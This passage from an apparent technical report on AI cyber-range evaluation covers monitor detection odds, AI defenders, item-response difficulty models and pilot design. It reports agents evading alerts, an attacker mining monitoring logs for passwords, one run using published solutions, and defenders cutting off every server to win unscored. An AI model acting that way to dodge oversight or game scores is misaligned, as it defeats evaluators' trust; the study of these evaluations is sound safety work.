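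Logging alone affects difficulty only if detection counts in the score. In *StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026), for example, a run counts as a "safe success" if the agent solves the task and most of a panel of three language-model judges find that it worked discreetly. Dawson and Wood ran eight models five times on each of 14 small tasks, and no model's safe success rate exceeded 54%. They count the other successes as "reckless", so the two rates add up to the ordinary success rate and show how much difficulty the stealth requirement adds. However, the judges read transcripts rather than alerts and also penalise destructive changes and carelessness with credentials, so the score doesn't show what a real monitor would have caught.

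The AI Security Institute said in April 2026 that its ranges had no active defenders and did not penalize models for triggering alerts. The Zero Energy range also had no security team watching it, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

### The chance of staying unnoticed

Suppose a monitor notices each action with probability q, independently of the others, and the first alert ends the run. The agent then stays unnoticed through n actions with probability

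P(unnoticed) = (1 − q)ⁿ.

On RangeBench, Kimi-K3 made a median of 104 tool calls in the smallest networks and 177 in the largest. RangeBench's experiments don't vary detection, so the values of q here are invented.

| Chance of noticing each action (q) | Unnoticed through 104 calls | Unnoticed through 177 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 84% |
| 0.5% | 59% | 41% |
| 1% | 35% | 17% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 0.01% |

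If q were 0.5% and every run took the median number of calls, an alarm would lower Kimi-K3's success rate from 60.8% to about 36% in the smallest networks and from 50.2% to about 21% in the largest. The success rate in the largest networks would then be 43% lower than in the smallest, instead of 17% lower.

Anything that lengthens a run adds more difficulty when the attacker can be detected. The convincing decoys in *Honeyval* kept Claude Sonnet 4.6 busy for 46 to 74 interactions. At the same q, that much extra activity would lower the chance of staying unnoticed by 21% to 31%, even if the decoys reported nothing. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) similarly argues that defences that only delay an attacker are useful only if the defender has some chance of detecting the attacker in the meantime.

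A designer could easily set q too low or too high. In the table, an alarm with q at 0.1% makes little difference, while one at 5% stops nearly every run of this length. The right value depends on how many actions an attack takes, so the designer needs to measure that first.

Median run lengths can mislead because they include failed runs, and only the length of successful runs matters here. In the largest networks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded in 30.6% of runs with a median of 198 calls, and GPT-5.6-Luna in 19.2% with a median of 106. Applied to these medians, the same calculation lowers both success rates to 11.3%, which erases DeepSeek-V4-Pro's lead. But GPT-5.6-Luna often stopped early when it failed, so its median may understate the length of its successful runs. If those were as long as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, GPT-5.6-Luna would still be well behind.

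Evaluators could do better with existing data. Jiang and colleagues note when Kimi-K3 completed each objective in each of its recorded runs. An evaluator could count the actions in each successful run, apply the formula to that number and average the results, without running the agent again. The average wouldn't show how the agent would behave if it knew about the alarm.

The formula can also include a delay before the defenders respond. If the response takes effect d actions after the alert, an alert during the last d actions comes too late, so the exponent becomes n − d. With a delay of 50 actions, the 59% and 41% in the table rise to 76% and 53%.

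### Why real alerts don't fit one probability

In practice, some attack steps are more likely to be detected than others, and detections are not independent. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) describes a network model with 49 attack steps, 11 of which had their own sets of alert rules. In a range like that, the number of detections depends on which steps an attack uses as well as how many.

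If each action i has its own probability qᵢ of raising an alert, the chance of staying unnoticed is the product of all the (1 − qᵢ) terms. Suppose 100 of an agent's 104 calls each have a 0.1% chance of raising an alert, and the other four each have a 10% chance. The agent stays unnoticed 59% of the time, the same as if every call had a 0.5% chance. If a larger network adds 73 calls at 0.1% each, the chance of staying unnoticed falls to 55%, whereas it would fall to 41% if every call had a 0.5% chance. It would fall much further than 55% if the extra calls were more conspicuous.

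Alerts also tend to be correlated, since a rule that misses an action once will probably miss it again. Suppose the monitor is broken in half of the ranges and detects 1% of actions in the rest. The average detection rate is still 0.5%, but the chance of staying undetected rises to 68% over 104 calls and 58% over 177.

False alarms are also a problem if an alarm ends the run. In the incident response study, the average rate of false alerts for an attack step was 1.7% per time step, and 3.3% when the range included simulated users. At 3.3%, a single type of alert would go off by mistake in about half of all runs lasting 20 time steps. Simulated users make a range more realistic, but if an alarm ends the run, they could also make an agent fail for something it didn't do.

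The interval between checks is also a detection setting, even when the monitors cover the whole network. *BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated defence that checks for signs of intrusion in separate cycles. Some of its sensors report only the current state, so they miss any change that appears and disappears between two checks. If such a sensor checked once a minute and the change lasted 15 seconds, the sensor would catch it one time in four.

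### AI defenders in running ranges

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) contains the most extensive comparison of ranges with and without AI defenders. The attacker, Claude Opus 4.6 with standard security-testing tools, started with the entry point and its objectives but no network map or internal passwords.

The study used three tiers of ranges. The first was two PRO Labs, commercial training networks from Hack The Box. These don't allow outsiders to install a defender, so the researchers used them only to test attackers. In a 15-machine lab, Opus 4.6 captured 14 of 27 flags, hidden strings that prove access. One run reached 19, but the agent had looked up published solutions. The next tier was MHBench, an open-source platform. Opus 4.6 captured 67 of 164 flags across eight undefended MHBench networks, with an hour for each. The researchers added defenders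 to two of these networks. The top tier was two exercises from CYBER RANGES, a company that supplies military and government training. One exercise simulates a technology company with about 20 machines, and the other simulates a healthcare provider and a government agency with about 15 between them.

The defenders knew the network layout and had administrator passwords and monitoring tools. They could change firewall rules, stop processes, replace passwords, isolate machines and set up decoys. In the CYBER RANGES exercises, they had a 30-minute head start. On MHBench, the researchers compared a defender on one machine, a separate defender on every machine, and a single defender controlling the whole network. They tested each arrangement with both Opus 4.6 and a smaller model, alias2-mini.

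| Range and defence | No defender | Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHBench, 6 machines, one defended | 6 of 6 flags | 4 | 4 |
| MHBench, 6 machines, all defended | 6 of 6 flags | 0 | 0 |
| MHBench, 30 machines, one defended | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 | 18 to 20 |
| MHBench, 30 machines, all defended | 20 of 30 flags | 0 | 0 |
| Technology company | 11 machines | 6 | 11 |
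| Healthcare provider and agency | 16 machines | 0 | 0 |

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues summarise this as a fall in attacker success to between 0 and 55%. The 55% comes from the technology company, which lost six machines with Opus 4.6 defending and 11 without a defender. They leave out the weaker results. When the defender protected only one machine, the attacker still captured 60% to 70% of the flags, and alias2-mini didn't reduce the number of machines lost at the technology company. The defence rates on MHBench can also look too favourable, because the study counts flags that the attacker never captured even without a defender. It credits one defender with protecting 33% of the flags in a session where the attacker took 20 of 30, the same number as with no defence.

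Most conditions had only one session, which makes the CYBER RANGES results especially hard to interpret. In the technology company's two undefended sessions, the attacker took 6 and 11 machines, although crashes limited the first. It took 6 against Opus 4.6, which is within that range. The sessions differed more clearly in length. The one against Opus 4.6 lasted over 12 hours, compared with about four for the undefended session in which the attacker took 11 machines.

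In the other exercise, the attacker took 16 machines without opposition over several sessions totaling about 48 hours. The two defended sessions, in which the attacker took none, lasted under seven hours and under five. The first undefended session lasted just over four hours, and the attacker took three machines. Because that session is closer in length to the defended ones, three is a fairer baseline than 16, and it makes the defenders' effect look much smaller.

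The MHBench results are more convincing. The attacker captured no flags in the eight sessions where defenders covered every machine, and most of the flags in both undefended baselines. If defence made no difference, there would be a 1 in 45 chance that the two sessions with captures were both the undefended ones.

### Blocking everyone is not detection

The successful MHBench defenders mostly won by closing the network before the attack began. In the 30-machine network, they changed the firewalls so that every server became unreachable. A real company couldn't operate that way, but the score didn't penalise disruption, so the defenders had no reason to keep the services working. An attacking agent that fails in such a network may be facing an unsolvable scenario rather than a hard one.

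When Boboila and colleagues score a defence, they include the disruption it causes. A generator could similarly check for disruption by having simulated employees log in and use the services throughout the run. If they can't, the evaluator shouldn't count the attacker's failure as evidence of difficulty.

Detection mattered more in the healthcare and government exercise. The Opus 4.6 defender noticed the attacker after 32 minutes and contained it 16 minutes later. A faster attacker might have spread by then, since Boboila and colleagues cite an average of 29 minutes for real intruders to get from their first machine to a second. The alias2-mini defender never noticed the attacker in the same exercise, but the attack failed anyway because the range already had strong passwords and limits on repeated logins.

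Early detection also didn't guarantee success. At the technology company, alias2-mini noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes, while Opus 4.6 took about two hours. But alias2-mini didn't replace any passwords, and it locked itself out four hours in. A designer who measured only the time to the first alert would have rated alias2-mini the stronger defender.

Monitoring can help the attacker. Opus 4.6 replaced the technology company's passwords but left the monitoring system's default passwords in place. The attacker got into the monitoring system and found one of the new passwords in its logs. In attack-graph terms, the monitoring system had added another route to the target. If raising a detection setting adds monitoring servers, the generator needs to check whether those servers add routes like this.

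The size of the effect also depends on how noisy the attacker is. The researchers told Opus 4.6 to be stealthy, but it still triggered thousands of alerts, so they acknowledge that their results probably overestimate how well the defenders would detect a quieter attacker.

### Can a designer set the defender's strength?

MHBench varies how much of the network the defenders cover, but the results jump from almost no effect to complete prevention. The 30-machine network has ten web servers with the same flaw, so protecting one leaves nine open to attack. Even a defender that independently protected each server 90% of the time would protect all ten only 35% of the time. In networks with many equivalent routes, covering more machines may barely affect the attacker's success until coverage is almost complete. Testing with four, seven or nine of the web servers defended would show where the change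 occurs.

*ZERO-APT* (Zheng and Zhu, 2026) comes closer to varying detection by degrees. After each attacker turn, a language model reads the system logs, and a judge model decides whether the defender caught the action. Zheng and Zhu ran five Windows scenarios 20 times each at three levels of defence.

| Defence level | What the defender has | Attacks detected | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
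| Low | Logs mixed with ordinary activity | 3.3% | 47.8% |
| Medium | Clean logs and four detection rules | 31.4% | 3.8% |
| High | The same, plus information about the attacker's methods and earlier detections | 49.1% | 2.7% |

The attacker's success rate fell at each successive level, as intended. The setting doesn't isolate the effect of alert coverage, however, because moving from low to medium both cleans the logs and adds rules. The low level is also an odd starting point, since the defender at that level flags harmless activity far more readily than attacks.

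In *ZERO-APT*, a detected attacker loses a turn but the run continues, so the survival formula would badly overstate the difficulty of these scenarios. At the high level, an attacker that needed five turns would stay unnoticed only about 3% of the time. The judge also explains what gave the attack away, which a real intruder wouldn't be told. A designer therefore has to hold constant what the attacker learns after a failed action, as with other parts of the defence.

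A defender's behaviour is easier to reproduce when it follows fixed rules than when it relies on a language model. BlueSTAR combines both, and Boboila and colleagues tested it against seven attack chains on two live ranges. When one attack left only ambiguous signs, the rules alone failed to protect any of the five objectives, while the full system protected them all. Against an attacker that kept returning with the same stolen credential, the rules ended each session but never blocked the credential, whereas the full system did block it. Adding the language model didn't weaken containment of any attack that the rules already handled. The same change in defence can therefore matter a lot for one attack path and little for another.

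Singer and colleagues used their Perry framework for their decoy experiments. It also lets operators specify a defence and run it in different emulated networks, and they used it to test 55 scenarios. With a specified defence, an evaluator can repeat the same response to the same alert, although network delays and the agent's choices will still vary.

To measure how detection affects difficulty, an evaluator could take one RangeBench chain and vary only the share of machines with monitors, then separately vary the delay before a fixed response. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 50% to 40%, the evaluator would need nearly 400 runs at each setting. These runs would cost much less with a rule-based defender than with a team of language-model agents.

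### When defenders improve too

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that AI defenders will keep ranges challenging, because better models will improve both attack and defence. That could make a good contest, but it makes a poor measuring scale. If δ is the defender's strength, the item response formula becomes

log-odds of success = θ − β − δ.

Suppose the range has a difficulty β of 0, and the agent's ability θ and the defender's strength δ are both 1. The agent then succeeds against the defender half the time. If θ and δ both rise to 3, it still succeeds half the time, although its success rate on the undefended range has risen from 73% to 95%. An evaluator who tested only on the defended range would miss the improvement.

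Attack and defence abilities also needn't improve together. alias2-mini captured no flags as an attacker on MHBench, but as a defender there it stopped Opus 4.6 as often as Opus 4.6 did when defending. A new model might improve mainly at one of the two, so the difficulty of the range could drift in either direction.

A defender that remembers earlier runs could change a scenario's difficulty even if its model stays the same. The tenth agent tested would then face a better-prepared opponent than the first. To prevent such drift, an evaluator can reset the defender's memory before each run and keep its model version, instructions and permissions fixed. A language-model defender will still act differently from run to run, so the evaluator has to estimate its strength from repeated runs. When that defender becomes too weak to challenge new agents, the evaluator can introduce a stronger one and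 run the same agents against both to measure the difference.

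## Comparing the parameters on one scale

In the item response formula, a defender's strength is one more number to subtract from the agent's ability. A designer can treat every generator parameter this way. The designer can then measure on one scale how much difficulty two extra hops, forty extra machines or a missing network map adds, and see which settings matter most.

Log-odds work better than percentage points as a common scale for the parameters. A setting that lowers one agent's success rate from 50% to 38% can't also take 12 points from an agent that starts at 5%, but it can lower both agents' log-odds by the same amount. A 50% success rate has log-odds of 0, while 73% and 5% have log-odds of about 1 and −2.9. Subtracting 0.5 from the log-odds lowers 50% to 38% and 5% to 3%.

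The additive model gives each setting a fixed cost. For agent a and scenario s,

log-odds of success = θₐ − (η₁x₁ₛ + η₂x₂ₛ + … + ηₖxₖₛ).

Here θₐ is the agent's ability, each x is the value of one setting, such as the number of hops, and each η is the difficulty added by raising that setting by one. If a hop adds 0.4 and a background host adds 0.01, then two more hops and 40 more hosts add 1.2 for any agent. An agent that succeeded 73% of the time would drop to 45%, and one that succeeded 50% of the time would drop to 23%.

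### From exam questions to AI benchmarks

The psychologist Gerhard Fischer published this model in 1973 as the linear logistic test model. *Linear Logistic Test Modeling with R* (Baghaei and Kubinger, 2015) describes his first application, a calculus test with 29 questions. Fischer listed which of eight rules, such as the quotient rule, each question required, and estimated a difficulty for each rule. He predicted each question's difficulty by adding up the difficulties of the rules it required. These predictions correlated at 0.87 with the difficulties estimated directly from students' answers, so the rules explained about three-quarters of the variation in difficulty.

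The model doesn't always work this well. Kubinger tried it on a university statistics exam, and the operations he had listed didn't explain the questions' difficulty until he added each question's length and position in the booklet. A generated range could likewise be hard because of something its designer didn't list. Baghaei and Kubinger warn that a list revised to fit the data needs checking on a fresh sample. They also say the ordinary item response model must fit first, because difficulty can't be broken into parts unless the questions have a consistent order of difficulty.

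Security tasks may not fully meet that condition. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven agents on 250 vulnerability-repair tasks. The best four agents had success rates within three points of each other, but which agent did best depended on the class of weakness. In four attempts per task, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 33 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never solved, and GPT-6 Astra solved 17 that Claude Opus 5.5 never did.

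Fischer's model also assumes that two questions with the same features are equally hard. This is unrealistic for generated ranges, since two three-hop networks can contain very different exploits. Explanatory item response models, the broader family that includes Fischer's, can add a term εₛ for whatever makes scenario s harder or easier than its settings predict. If these terms are large, the settings control little of the difficulty.

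AI evaluators have used several versions. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) uses one feature, the logarithm of the time a human expert needs. Peters (2025) applied the same method to cyber tasks in *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*. The method isn't strictly additive, because it lets success fall more steeply with task length for some agents than for others.

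In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) predicted the difficulty of coding tasks as a weighted sum of many features, including the problem statement, the tests and a language model's ratings. On all four benchmarks, their predictions beat a baseline that used only each agent's average success rate. They also split ability into one number for the model and another for the scaffold, which let them predict results for new pairings of the two.

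*SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest example to a range generator, a system that generates vulnerability-repair tasks. The system has twelve difficulty settings, such as the number of files, vulnerabilities and attack paths. After each batch of tests, it estimates how the settings relate to difficulty, then chooses settings for the remaining tasks. It reached a target level of precision with 244 tasks, compared with 328 when it generated tasks at random. This reduction doesn't show how accurately the settings predict difficulty, because the system can correct poor predictions after each batch.

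### What RangeBench's rates imply

RangeBench varies three parameters that can be compared using the additive model. Jiang and colleagues report success rates, and the log-odds reductions below are this report's own calculations from those rates. Each cell also gives the reduction in percentage points.

| Agent | Withholding the full information package | Two more hops | About 43 more machines |
|---|---|---|---|
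| Kimi-K3 | 1.93 (40 points) | 0.81 (18) | 0.43 (11) |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.76 (30) | 0.88 (22) | 0.42 (10) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.86 (28) | 0.88 (22) | 0.45 (10) |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1.87 (19) | 0.95 (21) | 0.54 (10) |

The loss from withholding the information was about twice the loss from adding two hops, which was about twice the loss from adding 43 machines. Each loss was also similar across agents of very different ability, as an additive model predicts. Most of the support for log-odds comes from the information column, where the loss varied twofold in points but by only about 10% in log-odds. The other columns don't favour either scale overall, though the losses for network size are more even in points.

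The ranking depends partly on how far Jiang and colleagues moved each setting. One hop had about the same effect as 43 machines, so comparing those two changes would have shown a tie. The information package combines several aids, and it has no natural equivalent in hops. A designer can make the comparison more useful by choosing changes that take similar effort to build, or that cover the range of values the generator will use.

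The hop column has another weakness, because it compares the first and third objectives within the same runs. An agent can't reach the third objective without reaching the first, so the success rate could not have risen between them. The later hops also use different exploits, so the column measures the drop in success along these particular chains, which may differ from the drop caused by adding two hops to a path.

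Jiang and colleagues ran each agent once on each range at each information level. One run can't distinguish a hard range from an unlucky attempt, although averaging over 287 chains still gives a usable success rate. Their cautious 95% margin for that rate is

√(ln(2 / 0.05) / (2 × 287)) = 0.080,

or 8 points. It doubles to 16 for a difference between matched variants, because that difference can be anywhere from −1 to 1. Every agent's loss from missing information exceeds 16 points, while every loss from larger networks is smaller.

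Pooling easy and hard chains probably makes the effects of all the settings look too small. For example, if an agent completes one chain 88% of the time and another 12% of the time, its average is 50%. A setting that lowers the log-odds of completing each chain by 1 reduces these rates to 73% and 5%. The average falls to 39%, a drop of only 0.45 in log-odds. Fitting the model to individual runs, with a separate term for each chain, would avoid this error.

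### When the costs don't add up

The additive model says that a hop costs the same whatever the agent knows. Jiang and colleagues' recorded runs of Kimi-K3 contradict this.

| What Kimi-K3 knew | First objective | All three objectives | Cost of the last two hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services, vulnerabilities and credentials | 73.7% | 55.7% | 0.80 |
| Address, goal and network map | 52.5% | 19.9% | 1.49 |
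| Address and goal | 46.3% | 15.1% | 1.58 |

The last two hops added about twice as much difficulty when the agent had to find the weaknesses itself. This difference is too large to attribute to chance, even if all runs on the same chain at the same information level always had the same outcome. The likely reason is that the agent needs information about the weaknesses at every hop, so withholding it adds more difficulty on a longer path. The 1.93 in the previous table is therefore the effect of withholding this information on a three-hop path, and it would probably be smaller on a shorter one.

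Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the difficulty one setting adds depends on the value of another. The model can include it with an extra term such as γx₁x₂, where γ measures how much one setting changes the difficulty added by the other. Detection should interact with network size in the same way. In the invented example where each action has a 0.5% chance of being detected, the larger network adds 0.43 to the difficulty for Kimi-K3 without the alarm and nearly 0.8 with it.

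A fixed cost per hop is also wrong in theory. If an agent completes each hop 90% of the time, independently, the second hop costs 0.75 log-odds units and the tenth costs only 0.17. If hop i has its own difficulty βᵢ, the odds of failing somewhere on the path are

(1 + e^(β₁−θ)) × (1 + e^(β₂−θ)) × … − 1.

For an agent that rarely fails at any hop, this is close to the sum of the e^(βᵢ−θ) terms. The whole path then behaves like a single task of difficulty ln(Σe^βᵢ), which depends mostly on the hardest hop.

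Irregular uses nearly the same formula to rate scenarios. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a system in which experts score each step, usually from 0 to 10, before any AI attempts the scenario. The program combines n step scores s₁ to sₙ as

ln(Σe^sᵢ − (n − 1)),

then adds up to 2 points for the work of planning and coordinating the operation. Before that addition, three steps scored 3 give a total of 4.1, and ten such steps give 5.3. Three steps scored 3, 3 and 6 give 6.1, so one hard step counts for more than seven additional easy ones.

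These scores estimate difficulty for people, which can differ from difficulty for AI. NIST's *New Report*, from February 2026, found that question writers' difficulty labels on a science benchmark were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for 22 language models. SOLVE+ could still be the basis for a better feature in the additive model. A designer could measure how hard each exploit is for agents, combine the measurements with the logarithmic formula, and use the result in place of the hop count.

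### Why hand-built ranges can't separate the settings

Estimating the parameters' effects from existing ranges would take less work, but the settings of those ranges tend to change together. AISI's two hand-built ranges, with 32 and 7 steps, differ in length, equipment and the difficulty of individual steps. Any one of these differences could fully explain a gap in results between the two. Deng and colleagues likewise compared short web challenges with a multi-step attack on a network, so attack length and type of environment changed together.

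More ranges help only if the settings vary separately. In a regression on AgentCyberRange's eight ranges, the 0.85 correlation between decoys and network segments would multiply the variance of both estimated costs by

1 / (1 − 0.85²) = 3.6.

An evaluator would need about 29 ranges to match the precision of eight uncorrelated ones. Repeating runs on the same eight ranges wouldn't fix this. A model with seven settings and a baseline would also fit the eight success rates perfectly, whether or not the settings affected success.

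In an international exercise, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, tested two unnamed models on two sets of hacking puzzles, Cybench and InterCode. They varied one setting at a time: the prompt, the available tools, or the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The choice of benchmark affected success most, but the benchmarks differ in so many ways that this result doesn't identify a setting a designer could adjust. Prompts and tools had no significant effect. Higher temperatures hurt one model but not the other, so the effect of temperature depended on the agent.

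### A better experiment

A generator can avoid these correlations by varying its settings in every combination. Five settings with two values each, such as path length, network size, decoys, a second route and an alarm, make 32 combinations. If the evaluator generates 25 scenarios for each combination and runs the agent once on each scenario, there are 800 runs, with 400 at each value of each setting. Every run contributes to all five comparisons. Testing the settings one at a time, with 400 runs for a baseline and 400 for each change, would take 2,400 runs and couldn't reveal interactions between settings.

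The exploits for every combination should come at random from the same pool. The changes to the parameters should also be modest, since a combination that the agent always or never solves provides very little information. If each of five changes lowers the log-odds of success by 0.8, and the combinations are centred on a 50% success rate, the easiest combination would have a success rate of 88% and the hardest 12%.

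The number of runs follows from the smallest effect worth detecting. A fall from 55% to 45% is 0.4 log-odds units, about the cost of the larger networks on RangeBench. The number of runs needed at each value of the setting is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

= 7.84 × 0.495 / 0.01 ≈ 390.

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. Detecting a fall half as large would take nearly 1,600 runs at each value. Detecting an interaction, where changing one setting causes a fall 10 points larger at one value of a second setting than at another, would take about four times as many runs in total as detecting a 10-point main effect.

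The calculation assumes independent runs, but repeated runs on one scenario are correlated. When Pu and colleagues tested an agent twice on 100 kernel vulnerabilities, the results of the two rounds had a correlation of 0.64. If each scenario gets m runs and their correlation is ρ, the total number of runs must rise by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ρ at 0.6, detecting the fall from 55% to 45% takes the following numbers of runs.

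| Runs per scenario | Scenarios at each value | Total runs at each value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 390 | 390 |
| 2 | 312 | 624 |
| 5 | 265 | 1,326 |
| 10 | 250 | 2,496 |

Even with unlimited repeats, the evaluator would need 234 scenarios. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that knowing an agent's exact chance of success on every tested task still leaves uncertainty about untested ones. Ignoring the correlation can make chance differences look real, according to *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*. Its comparison favours multilevel regression, which separates variation between tasks from variation between runs. AISI has released free software for this, introduced in *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025).

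With matched variants, the same correlation reduces the number of chains needed. If the outcomes of a chain's two variants have a correlation of 0.6, and the setting affects every chain about equally, the evaluator needs only about 156 chains, each run once at each value. Some repeats are still worthwhile, because they show whether an unexpected failure came from a hard scenario or an unlucky run. Two or three runs on a random subset of scenarios may be enough.

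### Choosing the budget deliberately

A time or token limit can distort every estimated effect in the model. If long and short paths have the same one-hour limit, the estimated effect of path length includes the effect of running out of time. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that success rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, and that newer models gain more from additional tokens. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That gain is 2.1 log-odds units, which is larger than the reduction from any one of the three changes on RangeBench.

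A fixed budget is reasonable if the evaluator reports it and takes it into account when interpreting the results. The AI Security Institute limits one set of tests to 2.5 million tokens per task to compare results over time, and acknowledges that this understates what the best models can do. For a generator, making the budget a sixth setting and estimating how it interacts with path length and network size would be more informative.

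The evaluator can do much of this without extra runs by giving every run the largest token budget and recording how many tokens it used before succeeding. A run that succeeds after 3 million tokens counts as a success at a budget of 5 million and a failure at 2 million. Seah and colleagues used this method for budgets from 10,000 to 5 million tokens. An agent that knows its budget might behave differently under a smaller one, so the evaluator should check the calculation with a few runs at smaller budgets.

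Seah and colleagues also found that reaching the limit doesn't prove that the limit caused the failure. One model used up its 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench runs, yet doubling the limit barely raised its success rate. It often repeated plans that had already failed. Likewise, the time limit may not have caused the failures of the RangeBench agents that ran out of time in large networks.

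### Predicting ranges that no agent has tried

A model with enough settings can fit past results well and still predict new ones badly. The evaluator should therefore set aside some chains, along with all their variants, before fitting the model. If one variant of a chain stayed in the fitting data, the model could predict the others well by memorizing the chain rather than estimating how much each setting adds to difficulty. Setting aside a whole combination of settings, such as long paths in large networks, would also test whether these effects add up where the model has no data.

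*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* draws on 415,470 results from 17 benchmarks and warns that a model can predict agents' successes well while estimating task difficulty poorly. The usual score, AUC, is the chance that the model assigns a higher probability of success to a random success than to a random failure, with ties counting as half. If half the agents solve 90% of tasks and the other half solve 10%, a model that uses only the agent's identity, and no information about the tasks, gets an AUC of 0.9. The evaluator should therefore also compare predicted and measured difficulty for the scenarios set aside.

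The differences between the two are estimates of the ε terms, and their spread shows how precisely the generator controls difficulty. If the ε terms have a standard deviation of 1 log-odds unit, most ranges built to give an agent a 50% success rate will have true rates between 12% and 88%. Such a generator could set the average difficulty of a large group of ranges fairly accurately, but not the difficulty of any one range.

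## Building and checking a difficulty ladder

If individual ranges can miss their intended difficulty by that much, a designer has to work with groups of them. A difficulty ladder is a series of such groups, called rungs, whose order and spacing the designer has measured. Suppose a ladder has five rungs, with each rung one log-odds unit harder than the one below, and all scenarios within a rung are equally hard. An agent that succeeds half the time on the middle rung would succeed in 88%, 73%, 50%, 27% and 12% of runs, from the easiest rung to the hardest. An evaluator could place a new agent on this scale by finding the rung where it succeeds about half the time.

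### What a ladder has to show

The rungs must be in order of difficulty, and only test results can show that they are. *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (2026) describes a system that generated 9,074 school exam questions. An automated judge accepted 96.5% of the gap-filling questions meant to be easy and 95.4% of those meant to be hard. The paper notes that these figures don't show whether students would find the hard ones harder, because no students had answered the questions.

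The spacing between a ladder's levels also needs to be known, because steps that look equal can add very different amounts of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. Difficulty for AI rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human working time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

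Scenarios made with the same settings, called siblings, should be about equally hard. Suppose the rungs are one log-odds unit apart and the difficulty of siblings has a standard deviation of 1. A random scenario from one rung will then be harder than a random scenario from the next rung up 24% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.5, this happens 8% of the time.

The order of the rungs also has to hold for different agents. If long paths stop one agent and convincing decoys stop another, no single order of long-path and decoy-filled rungs will fit both.

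The top rungs should be too hard for the best current agent, so that the ladder can measure its successors. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues put their agents and 250 vulnerability-repair tasks on one scale and estimated that the strongest agent would solve 66 of the tasks less than half the time (uncertainty range 48 to 78). Such headroom can disappear within one model generation, as it did on Zero Energy.

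### How much siblings vary

Exam designers have generated questions by rule since the 1970s. Sommer and Arendasy (2025), in *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, explain that a generator changes two kinds of feature in a question template. *Radicals* affect difficulty, such as the number of rules in a puzzle. *Incidentals* are surface details that shouldn't affect it, such as people's names. If questions that differ only in incidentals are equally hard, the designer can measure the template's difficulty once and apply it to every question the template produces. Sommer and Arendasy note that questions from the same template sometimes vary too much in difficulty for this to work.

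In a generated range, machine names, addresses and passwords are probably incidentals, while path length is a radical. The vulnerability chosen at each hop is also a radical, because some exploits are much harder than others. A generator that fills a three-hop layout from a catalogue of exploits therefore has to match the exploits for difficulty to produce siblings of equal difficulty.

Sommer and Arendasy review studies of generators based on theories of how people solve the questions. In most of these studies, the radicals explained 49% to 80% of the variance in difficulty. On a ladder of five evenly spaced rungs, two scenarios picked at random from neighbouring rungs would be in the wrong order 31% of the time if the radicals explained 49% of the variance, and 16% of the time if they explained 80%. Simulations suggest that at 80% or more, predicted difficulties can replace measured ones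 if each test includes a few extra questions. A range designer who reached that level could add new scenarios without piloting each one.

Experts can easily overlook details that affect difficulty. For *Automated Item Generation* (2023), Westacott, Badger and colleagues made four versions of each of 50 medical exam questions by changing details such as the patient's age or the description of a symptom. At 12 UK medical schools, 2,218 final-year students took the resulting papers. On 21 of the 46 questions kept, the share of correct answers differed by at least 15 percentage points between versions. For one question about kidney stones, the share ranged from 30% to 60%, apparently depending on whether the pain matched the textbook description. Expert panels estimated that a barely competent student would have a 52% to 60% chance of answering each of those four versions correctly.

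Each school used only one of the four papers, so some of these differences may come from the schools. Average scores on the papers ranged from 55% to 65%, which could explain a gap of about 10 points on a typical question but probably not one of 30.

Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026), in *Capture the Flags*, ran a similar test with hacking puzzles. They made 24 versions of each of 16 puzzles by rewriting the code without changing its behaviour or the underlying flaw, and checked that the original solution still worked. They then ran 13 model configurations five times on each version. Renaming variables and adding comments left the average success rate at 96%. Adding several kinds of redundant code lowered it to 64%, and scrambling the code with an obfuscation tool lowered it to 28%.

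A designer could get about three rungs from the 24 kinds of version, with a large gap between the hardest and the middle one. The 12 kinds that used the obfuscation tool all had success rates between 23% and 29%, with overlapping margins of error. Two others had rates of 56% and 64%, and the remaining ten were all above 80%.

### From settings to a tested ladder

A designer could build a ladder of generated ranges as follows:

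1. Choose settings for each rung, using the additive model to spread the predicted difficulties evenly.
2. Generate siblings for each rung, with exploits of matched difficulty, and confirm that every scenario is solvable.
3. Run a pilot with several agents of very different ability, all with the same budget.
4. Fit an item response model to estimate each scenario's difficulty, and calculate the average and spread for each rung.
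5. Examine the scenarios that don't fit. Discard the broken ones, and move those that are merely harder or easier than expected.
6. Generate fresh scenarios with the final settings, predict each agent's success rate on every rung, and test the predictions.

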